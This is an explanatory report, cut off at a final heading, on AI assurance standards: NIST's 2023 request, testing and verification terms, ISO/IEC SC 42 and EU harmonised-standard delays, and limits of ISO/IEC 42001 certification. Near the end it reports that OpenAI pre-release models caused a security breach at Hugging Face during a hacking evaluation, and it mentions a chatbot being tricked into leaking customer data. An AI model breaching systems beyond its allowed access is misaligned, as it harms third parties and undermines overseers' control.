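# International standards for trustworthiness, verification and assurance of AI systems

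## What did NIST ask about trustworthiness, verification and assurance?

International standards for AI are documents in which experts from many countries agree on how organisations should build, manage or test AI systems. A hospital, bank or regulator deciding whether to rely on a system might want standards that set rules for how the company behind it runs its work and provide methods for checking what the system does. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, asked the public for help with both.

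NIST (2023) published its request for information on 21 December and took comments until 2 February 2024. It was carrying out sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October. Anyone could reply, in up to 25 pages, on any number of the topics. NIST preferred specific, usable information to general statements about challenges. It refused confidential material, so developers could not submit commercially sensitive evidence about testing.

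The notice has three parts. In the first, on section 4.1, NIST asked for material for guidelines on managing the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), evaluating what AI systems can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. In the second, on section 4.5, it asked about labelling and detecting AI-generated content. The third, on section 11, contains the line about trustworthiness.

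In section 11(b) of the order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for global engagement on AI standards, and a further 180 days to report on priority actions (Federal Register, 2023). He suggested four lines of effort for the plan: terminology, data practices, risk management, and "trustworthiness, verification, and assurance of AI systems". NIST expanded these into fourteen topics. It added "guidelines and standards for" to the start of Biden's phrase on trustworthiness and listed it fifth, between model training and risk management.

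That one line is the whole question. NIST did not rank the fourteen topics or define trustworthiness, verification or assurance. The entry on data is more detailed, and even mentions the representation of low-resource languages. The first part of the notice offers respondents more guidance. There, NIST asked about gaps in the metrics and benchmarks for measuring safety, security and trustworthiness, and whether evaluation methods hold up over time and across sectors. NIST probably didn't intend this split, which arose because it worked through the order section by section. Still, the hard questions about measurement ended up under domestic guidelines, while the part on international standards does little more than name the topic.

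### The terms, and a hospital that wants to buy a triage tool

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI triage tool that reads patients' symptoms and vital signs on arrival and ranks how urgently they need a doctor. NIST's *Outline* (July 2025), a proposal for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), has a table that clarifies most of the vocabulary.

Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a defined and documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. When the hospital compares three vendors, it is evaluating them.

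Verification is evaluation against a specification. If the vendor's specification requires the tool to produce a ranking within two seconds, and to give a low rank to no more than 5% of the true emergencies in a named set of past cases, an engineer can verify both without visiting the hospital. Validation is evaluation against the needs of the intended use, and NIST stresses that it requires knowledge of the user and the setting. At this hospital, half the patients may be over seventy, many may describe their symptoms through an interpreter, or the nurses may have learned to ignore software that raises too many alarms. The tool could meet its specification and still fail here, because whoever wrote the specification did not plan for these conditions.

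NIST uses "testing" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. A test is a measurement that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, and it is one of many methods of evaluation. Running the tool on 1,000 old cases and counting the right answers is a test, and so is sending it hundreds of queries at once to see whether it slows down. Interviewing the nurses after a month's trial is evaluation but not a test.

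A repeatable test can also measure the wrong thing. If the "right answers" in those 1,000 cases are the rankings that nurses gave at the time, the tool can score well by agreeing with the nurses, even where they failed to put the patients who were about to deteriorate first. Specialists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

Assurance is harder to define, and it is not on NIST's 2025 list of terms to define. It usually means confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim is true. The claim might be that the tool puts at least 95% of heart attacks at this hospital in its top category. The confidence should not exceed what the evidence supports. The vendor's verification report justifies confidence that the tool meets its specification, but very little confidence about how it performs on this hospital's patients.

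With AI, the evidence also tends to be weaker than a buyer of ordinary software would expect. According to NIST's outline, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and many results will be likelihoods rather than certainties. Results go out of date as the patients change or the vendor updates the model. Engineers normally check a complicated product's parts separately and then check how they fit together, but this works badly when the parts affect each other in unpredictable ways. Knowledge of the system is also split between the developer, who may never learn how a hospital uses the model, and the hospital, which cannot see inside it.

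NIST had already described trustworthiness in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Biden's order required the standards plan to follow the framework's principles. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics.

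| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief | What the hospital might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and keeps performing without failure under given conditions | Does it rank our patients accurately, month after month? |
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | What happens to a patient whose heart attack it misses? |
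| Secure and resilient | Resists attack, and copes with unexpected events or degrades safely | Can the nurses carry on if it goes down? |
| Accountable and transparent | Gives people information about the system and its outputs that suits their role | Who answers for a wrong ranking? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Lets people see how the system reached an output and what the output means in context | Can the doctor see why this patient ranked low? |
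| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Could someone infer a patient's identity from the model? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses harmful bias and discrimination | Does it rank some groups of patients too low? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as bearing on all of them. It sets no pass marks, so people have to choose the metrics and thresholds themselves. They also have to settle conflicts between characteristics. In one of NIST's examples, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. This approach is sensible for a guide to managing risk but awkward for anybody who wants to certify a product, because an assessor can't verify trustworthiness without specific criteria. For example, an assessor can verify that a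 tool for detecting heart attacks misses fewer than one in twenty, but only once somebody with the authority to do so has decided that this rate is acceptable.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) adopts the ISO and IEC definition of a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and that people have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets the requirements of a standard or a law. Certification is an independent body's written statement that something meets those requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to make such statements.

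If the triage vendor produces a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor has examined how the company manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard that covers how an organisation sets policies, handles risks and corrects faults. It does not assess how well any particular product performs.

### Why common standards, and who writes them

Trade is the oldest reason for wanting the same standards everywhere. Vendors sell in fewer countries when they must meet a different technical standard in each one, so the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers encourages governments to use international standards. Shared standards also make evidence comparable. If two triage vendors measure accuracy by different methods on different patients, the hospital cannot tell which tool is better, even if both report their figures honestly. Regulators benefit too, because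 governments with different laws can still use the same definitions and metrics, and companies then don't have to start over in each market.

Interoperability drives standards in telecommunications but matters less for AI. Phones from different makers have to share protocols to connect, whereas most AI systems work without a common interface. NIST therefore describes AI standards as tending to follow the technology, supplying shared vocabulary, governance norms and comparable ways of measuring.

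People assert these benefits of standards more confidently than the evidence supports. NIST concedes that most standards organisations do not track what happens to a standard after publication, beyond loose proxies such as sales and downloads. The agency does cite an estimate that its Advanced Encryption Standard had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. But that standard specifies an algorithm, which software either implements correctly or does not, and it is hard to see how the figure applies to a document about managing risk.

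The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, dominate the field. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, concentrates on standards that apply across sectors and leaves standards for sectors such as medicine or transport to specialist committees. By June 2024 SC 42 had published 28 projects and had 33 more in progress. NIST counted three of the published projects and four of those in progress as focused on measurement. Much of the rest dealt with concepts and governance.

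Other bodies also write AI standards, including the engineering association IEEE, the United Nations' telecommunication agency ITU, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC. The European committees write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Elsewhere, companies mostly adopt standards voluntarily, unless a law or contract requires them to.

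NIST cannot write an international standard on its own, which helps explain why it was asking questions. In the United States, hundreds of private-sector organisations develop standards, and federal agencies take part alongside many others. NIST coordinates federal work on AI standards but does not direct the private committees. Government has a larger role in the EU and China. NIST argues that the American arrangement produces standards that better reflect what users need, and that governments with more control can use standards for industrial policy and geopolitical influence. NIST is not a neutral judge of this, and it acknowledges in its plan that small companies, civil society groups and poorer countries often lack the money or training to take part. Standards may therefore leave out their views on what "fair" or "safe" should mean for a triage tool.

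The 2025 TEVV proposal shows the steps an American idea must go through to become an international standard. NIST writes a preliminary text, which it calls a zero draft, and gathers comments on it. It then gives the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project and SC 42 accepts it, members negotiate towards consensus as usual, and NIST expects to have no more influence from then on than any other contributor.

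### What became of the request

NIST received more than 65 comments on AI standards in general, not just on the line about trustworthiness. It also held listening sessions with companies, academics, civil society groups and officials from the United States and abroad. NIST posted a draft plan on 29 April 2024 and invited comments on it. Replies came from trade associations such as BSA and the Consumer Technology Association, and from Control AI, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the private US standards system, sent a joint response on behalf of the standards community on 31 May (ANSI, 2024).

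NIST received 57 comments on the draft and approved the final plan on 25 July 2024, a day before Biden's 270-day deadline. The plan sorted possible topics by how ready they were for standardisation.

The follow-up report to the president was due in the week of 20 January 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). A second order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to identify any agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110 that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them.

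NIST kept the standards plan after the revocation and reissued it in April 2025. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as minor editorial updates. The revocation removed the plan's presidential mandate and a reporting deadline, but the plan had never been legally binding.

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

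## Which parts of AI assurance are ready for international standards?

In its July 2024 plan, NIST sorted topics by four criteria. It asked whether experts and likely users had identified a clear need for an international standard, and whether involving other countries would make the standard better, quicker to develop or more widely used. It also considered how much would be gained by having the standard soon, for example because other standards would build on it. Finally, it asked whether there was enough research, or soon could be, to write a technically sound standard.

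NIST applied these criteria qualitatively and acknowledged that there is not yet a rigorous way to evaluate readiness. Its three tiers are informed opinion from mid-2024. The top tier contains topics that NIST considered urgent and ready. Topics in the middle tier need more scientific work or depend on standards that do not exist yet, and those in the bottom tier need basic research. The table covers the topics that matter most for assurance.

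| Topic | Tier | What could go ahead in 2024 | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Top | Updating the existing vocabulary standard for newer terms such as fine-tuning and red-teaming | |
| Measurement methods | Top | General methods, such as showing that a test has construct validity; tests for bias | Red-teaming; effects on people in realistic settings; whether mitigations work; tests for some safety risks |
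| Risk management | Top | Adapting existing frameworks and standards | How an organisation should decide what risk it will tolerate |
| Transparency between developers and users | Top | Documentation of models and data | Ways for users to report problems back to developers |
| Conformity assessment | Middle | Rules for assessing against ISO/IEC 42001 | Most other schemes, until the underlying standards exist |
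| Test datasets | Middle | | Agreement on what to test and how |
| Interpretability and explainability | Bottom | | Evidence of which techniques help people, and with what |

NIST put a topic in the top tier if research gave a strong basis for a standard on at least one part of it, so "measurement methods" counts as ready even though much of measurement was not. For a hospital buying an AI triage tool, for example, there was enough research in 2024 to standardise how a vendor shows that its accuracy test measures urgency and not just agreement with the nurses, or how it checks for bias against some groups of patients. There was less research on how to tell whether a new warning screen prevents mistakes, or how the tool affects patients on a crowded night, which are arguably the things a hospital most needs to know.

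Conformity assessment is in the middle tier because assessors cannot start until they have requirements to check against. Shared test datasets have a similar problem, because people must agree on what to measure before they can agree on test cases. NIST suggested that committees could save time later by writing standards in a form that assessors can use.

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for AI policy, ANSI called voluntary standards and conformity assessment "vital" to advancing fast-moving technologies (ANSI, 2025). ANSI, which represents more than 270,000 companies and organisations, also wanted to spare private innovators unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Its support for conformity assessment is unsurprising, because it coordinates the system that would supply much of this work. Its position is compatible with NIST's ordering, since conformity assessment can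 be vital and still have to wait for other work. By late 2024, SC 42 had already registered a project on how to develop conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which is listed in Genorma's *Standards search*, a catalogue of standards projects.

Interpretability is furthest from standardisation. Researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining an AI system's output, but NIST saw a significant gap in the evidence on how useful they are and for what. For example, a triage tool might highlight "chest pain" beside a patient it ranks as high priority. Researchers would have to test whether the highlight helps doctors catch wrong rankings, because a committee cannot settle that by consensus. NIST also raised the possibility that testing and transparency could bring some of the same benefits. If so, buyers may not need to wait for this research.

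### Why process standards came first

NIST would like AI standards to be performance-based where possible, setting an outcome and letting organisations decide how to reach it. "Miss fewer than one in twenty heart attacks" is a performance requirement, whereas "Keep a register of risks and review it every quarter" is a process requirement. The first needs an agreed way of counting misses, including which patients to count and who decides afterwards what was wrong with them. Without agreed metrics, people cannot write performance standards and have no common basis for calling a safeguard effective.

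That is why NIST considered process-oriented documents, such as its own risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, especially important for the time being. The argument is reasonable, but it justifies process standards only as a stopgap. A vendor that holds every review on time can still rely on a poor test.

NIST also warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be useless or harmful. Companies will probably ignore it if it is voluntary, and they may bear the cost for little benefit if a government makes it compulsory. A standard can also come too late, after the technology has moved on or the largest firms have built their products around their own methods. NIST thought AI might move too fast for the existing procedures for writing standards. As a compromise, it suggested publishing guidelines and technical reports first. These take less time to finish, but they are less prescriptive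 and usually reflect a weaker consensus.

### What SC 42 has done since 2024

The seven SC 42 projects that NIST counted as measurement work in June 2024 covered classifier performance, neural network robustness, data quality, language processing and benchmarking. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society. The subcommittee has grown since, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a standards seller's catalogue page, gave its total as 45 published standards in April 2026. The ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, is a better guide to progress on measurement than that total.

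Part 2 of the series came out in November 2025. According to ISO (2025), it applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. The hospital could use it to ask whether the vendor had tested for the right things, but would still have to decide for itself how many missed heart attacks were acceptable.

ISO (2026) describes Part 3 as guidance on approaches and processes for verification and validation, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It had reached a second final draft in 2026. In *ART/1*, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which follows SC 42's work for the UK, listed Part 3 and a report on benchmarking as being in the approval stage in June. BSI also listed a specification on assessing the reliability of AI systems, with drafting due to begin in October.

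Red-teaming, the subject of Part 7, is further behind. SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and ISO plans for the document to define terms, identify risks and lines of attack, and guide testers in planning and running an exercise on any kind of AI. In August 2026, the German standards institute DIN's project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Part 8 covers assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text in reply to prompts. A working group has prepared a draft, but ISO intends Part 8 to build on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 could hold it up.

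General methods come first and red-teaming later, which fits NIST's 2024 judgement fairly well. All four parts are technical specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when full agreement on an international standard is some way off. So even the published part represents a more tentative agreement than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

### NIST's attempt to go faster

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot called Zero Drafts. People had told NIST that AI standards must come quickly and must draw on a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Bringing in more people tends to slow a committee down, so under the pilot NIST does much of the consulting and drafting before the formal process begins.

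It first asks which topics to take up and how broad each should be. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. The text then goes to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42.

The pilot covers documentation and testing (TEVV), and documentation has moved faster. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), numbered AI 300-1, is NIST's first full draft and was published in July 2026, 16 months after the pilot began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) called it the first document released in the pilot. NIST took comments until 16 September and may revise the draft again before submitting it.

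The draft contains templates for describing a dataset or a model to the public. Some of its provisions are recommendations, and others are requirements that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. The standard would be voluntary, but an assessor could compare a vendor's document with the template and clearly determine whether it conforms, which few other parts of AI assurance allow at present. However, the assessor would be checking the document and not the model, so a vendor could publish a complete, conforming description of a model that performs badly.

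Amironesei and Dunietz also leave out whole AI systems. They consider the practice of documenting them less mature, with too little literature for a standard to build on, and they found no principled way to include some extra components and exclude others. Their definition of a model therefore covers only its architecture and parameters, and excludes even the filters that screen its output before a user sees it. This is a serious limit for the hospital, because a fault in any part of the system it is buying could harm a patient. Along with the model, that system includes the software that turns scores into rankings, the screen the nurses look at and perhaps a rule that overrides the model for infants.

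The testing draft has made less visible progress. On 30 July 2026 NIST still listed only the outline, which it had published a year earlier. The full draft will focus on a general framework for organisations to plan their testing, rather than on specific methods. This may be wise for a first document, since a framework can outlast any particular test. But two vendors could both follow the framework and still produce accuracy figures that aren't comparable.

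It is too early to tell whether Zero Drafts will save time overall. NIST had not yet submitted either text when it last updated the project's page in July 2026, and international negotiation, which is slow, comes after submission.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU tied its standards to a legal deadline. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal, so the legal presumption of compliance depends on its approval.

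JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They concern high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Some, such as quality management, risk management and record-keeping, are about processes and records. Others, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are closer to how the system behaves.

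CEN and CENELEC missed both of the European Commission's deadlines for harmonised AI standards, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and issued an updated request in June 2025 with a deadline of August. The first standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

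In mid-2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points their developers to a code of practice instead, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance.

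There was also a dispute about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, the public should be able to see who drafts them. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings published, and said a few large companies dominated the work. The group had already asked for some of this information, and the European Commission had replied that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

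The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law but do not draft the standards, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they involve small companies and civil society.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards organisations to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards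 for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. Her request matters because technical standards can contain value judgements. If a committee decides how accurate a system that screens job applicants must be, the applicants have good reason to want to know who took part in the decision.

### What the delay shows

One explanation for the delay is that the science is not ready. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI is unusually hard to standardise because systems behave unpredictably and depend on their data, and methods for evaluating them are immature. This would explain why the first harmonised standard to appear covers how organisations manage quality, while those on accuracy and robustness are unfinished.

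SC 42's history supports the same conclusion, without the complication of an EU deadline. At a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019, SC 42 set up a group to advise on a management system standard and took up a study of how verification and validation for AI differ from the traditional kind, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). It approved the management system project a year later and published the result, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It did not agree to ballot a verification and validation project until April 2022, and that document was still a draft in 2026. The document on checking systems has therefore taken much longer, even though it is only a technical specification. However, this is only one pair of projects, and committees also differ in their staffing and in how much companies want the result.

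Immature science cannot fully explain the delays, however. The European standard on quality management came out 18 months after the original deadline, even though NIST had judged in 2024 that process standards of this general kind had a strong basis. The timetable was probably unrealistic. The Commission gave the committees less than two years for ten subjects, and the AI Act was not final for more than half of that time. The revised request then allowed about two months. Drafts of all the harmonised standards existed by February 2025, when the Commission had a dozen officials review them. Turning those drafts into standards that the experts would agree on and the Commission would accept was evidently slow.

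The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reported that work on standards had accelerated significantly since December. Methods for evaluating AI are unlikely to have improved that much in two months. More effort or political pressure is a more likely cause, which suggests that at least some of the earlier delay was avoidable.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment bought time without fixing this. If she is right, the committees are struggling because they have to turn excessive demands into technical rules, and better science would help only a little. But even under a lighter law, the hospital would need to know how accurate and robust its triage tool is, so the measurement problem would remain.

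The extra time will probably help most with standards on processes and records, where the committees mainly need to reach agreement and satisfy the Commission. It is less certain to help with standards on accuracy and robustness. The committees could meet the new dates by letting each provider choose and justify its own metrics, but then buyers could not compare the results.

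## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose its own metrics, which is partly why companies could get certified to it while the EU's committees were still working on accuracy. A certificate is good evidence that an organisation manages some of its AI work as the standard requires, but weak evidence about how its AI systems behave.

Suppose, for example, that a firm with sixty employees sells online retailers a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The firm rents its language model from a large developer. A retailer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before signing a contract.

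### Inside the standard

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard. Its structure matches that of other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a firm that already follows one of those can build on it. The clauses form a cycle in which, roughly, clauses 4 to 6 cover planning, 7 and 8 cover doing, 9 covers checking and 10 covers acting on what the checks reveal.

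| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might inspect at the chatbot firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers, who has a stake in it and what role the organisation plays | The written scope, and the firm's account of what it does and what the model's developer does |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the name of whoever reports on it to top management |
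| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess effects on people, set objectives | The risk register, impact assessment and list of controls |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and keep control of changes | Test results and approvals for recent releases |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Complaint figures, the last internal audit, minutes of meetings |
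| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements, and remove their causes | The record of what staff did after the chatbot invented a discount |

Clause 6 contains much of the standard's AI-specific content. The firm sets risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. It then identifies risks, estimates how likely they are and how they would affect the firm, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results.

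The firm chooses controls, such as a policy, a review step or a technical filter, for the risks it wants to reduce. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The compliance website RiskProfs lists their subjects as policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and third parties. The firm has to compare its own controls with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one.

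The organization then writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls it needs and justifies what it included and excluded. It can leave out controls from Annex A and add its own. Some companies, including the software maker SAP, publish this document. Finally, a designated manager must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

The firm also needs a process for assessing how its system could affect individuals, groups and society, through both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the chatbot, the assessment might cover a shopper who loses money because the bot gave the wrong refund deadline, or one who tricks the bot into revealing another customer's address.

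A firm that does this work honestly will probably find problems it had overlooked. But the firm sets its own risk criteria, except where a law or contract sets them. It could decide to accept wrong answers in one conversation out of ten, record its reasons and still conform.

### From accreditation to certificate

An accreditation body checks that a certification body is competent, and the certification body audits the firm. ISO publishes the standards but does not accredit or certify anyone. Company announcements can make this unclear. For example, Microsoft describes Mastermind, which issued one of its certificates, as "an ISO-accredited certification body".

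The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the firm does what its documents say. If they are satisfied, the certification body issues a certificate, which is typically valid for three years with a surveillance audit every year. The firm needs a recertification audit to renew it. The certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope.

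ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifying management systems of any kind. In 2024, NIST judged that rules for assessing against ISO/IEC 42001 could go ahead, and ISO (2025) published them as ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. Companies could therefore get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for about a year and a half before an international standard specifically for their auditors was published. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as criteria when they assess certifiers (IEC, 2025).

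Most of the additions concern competence. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time practical experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
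- recent auditing experience, amounting to at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

The team as a whole must also understand the client's sector and the kind of AI it uses. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can substitute experience of three information security audits for the required experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits. This is reasonable because few people had audited AI management systems when the rules came out. An auditor with one year of AI experience can follow a firm's records and ask sensible questions about them, but probably can't judge whether a test of a language model is any good, although a colleague on the team may know more.

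Before the audit, the rules also require the client to report any confidential material it cannot show the auditors, which might include source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without this material. If not, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. A firm can obtain a certificate without showing the auditors its code or data, provided the certification body considers them unnecessary.

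Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services. The chatbot firm may announce that its management system is certified, but it may not put a certification label on the chatbot. A label would require a separate product certification scheme, in which the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could count as part of the evidence.

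This rule covers only labels, but it reflects what the auditors examined. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment does not validate the technical safety or security of the system that the organisation manages. Marketing can easily give the impression that it does. For example, *Building trust through responsible AI*, in which the customer-service AI company Intercom announces its certification, opens with the importance of "tools" being trustworthy.

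### How the chatbot firm passes

The firm chooses the development and operation of its retail chatbot as the scope. Before each release, its developers ask the chatbot 300 questions and require 95% correct answers. They wrote the questions themselves, in tidy English, from the retailers' published policies. After release, the firm counts complaints and investigates if more than 1% of conversations lead to one.

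The auditor looks at the last three releases, which scored 96%, 97% and 96%. She sees that complaints rose above 1% in March, that staff traced the problem to an outdated returns policy, and that someone now checks the policies every week. The engineer she interviews knows who can switch the chatbot off. Everything conforms, and the firm has done a lot right.

Real shoppers misspell product names, ask two things at once and describe situations that the policies don't cover. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong answer in 12% of real conversations. Most of the shoppers who get a wrong answer believe it, so they never complain. Nobody at the firm has checked a random sample of conversations, so neither the staff nor the auditor knows the error rate.

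A careful auditor might ask whether the 300 questions resemble what shoppers actually type, which is a question about construct validity. She could cite the requirement for valid risk assessments, and she may point out opportunities for improvement as long as she doesn't recommend a specific solution. But the standard sets no sample size, test method or maximum error rate. The firm could pass even if it had measured the 12% and a manager had accepted it.

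Technical testing can reveal problems that a review of documents misses. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that reads viewers' facial expressions for an art installation, where a film changes with their emotions. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers the technical properties of a single system. The original data contained too little information about race and age to judge fairness. Tests they ran while improving the system revealed further shortcomings, including inconsistent performance. This was one small system and the assessors had rebuilt it themselves, but their findings are consistent with the chatbot example.

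### Reading the scope

The client proposes the scope, so a buyer needs to know what a company's certificate covers. Mastermind's certificate for Microsoft covers Microsoft Security Copilot and the models in Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications. Microsoft says another certification covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version. Someone buying a different Microsoft AI product would have to check whether either applies.

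Scope also matters after an incident. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its pre-release models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026) later reported that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach.

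It is unclear from OpenAI's public pages whether it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time. One page lists an ISO/IEC 42001 management system under OpenAI's accreditations, covering its consumer and business products and models. In June 2026, StackPosture, a small website that tracks such claims, recorded this as a certification. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the disclosure, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its frameworks. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not this one.

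Even if OpenAI held a certificate with the scope it describes, it would be unclear whether "models" included unreleased ones in an internal test. Auditors certify a system for managing risk, and a certified organisation can still have a serious incident, so the breach would not show that they had made a mistake. At the next surveillance audit, the auditors could reasonably ask what the company had changed. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of seriously harmful incidents back to the relevant part of the management system.

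### Is it worth having?

The certificate has some value for the chatbot firm's customers. Somebody at the firm is now responsible for AI risks, and if the chatbot promises a refund it shouldn't have, there should be records that help explain why. A retailer with forty suppliers cannot inspect them all, so one audit that many buyers can rely on is useful. Colorado's original AI law also recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, according to Dhiman, although the state replaced that law in 2026. A certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

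Poor management can also cause harm that no accuracy test would reveal. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Investigators found technical failures, but also deficiencies in how the company communicated and reported the incident.

The objections are serious, though, because the standard sets no performance threshold and the client proposes what the certificate covers. A retailer that skips its own testing because of the certificate could end up worse off than one that didn't know about ISO/IEC 42001.

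Direct evidence that certification changes outcomes would require comparing certified firms with similar uncertified ones, to see whether the certified firms' AI systems make fewer errors or cause fewer incidents. Surve and colleagues describe no such comparison in their review of related work, and Dhiman does not offer one either, so the question seems to be open. For now, the case for certification rests on the plausible idea that firms that look for problems find more of them.

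### Who pays the auditor

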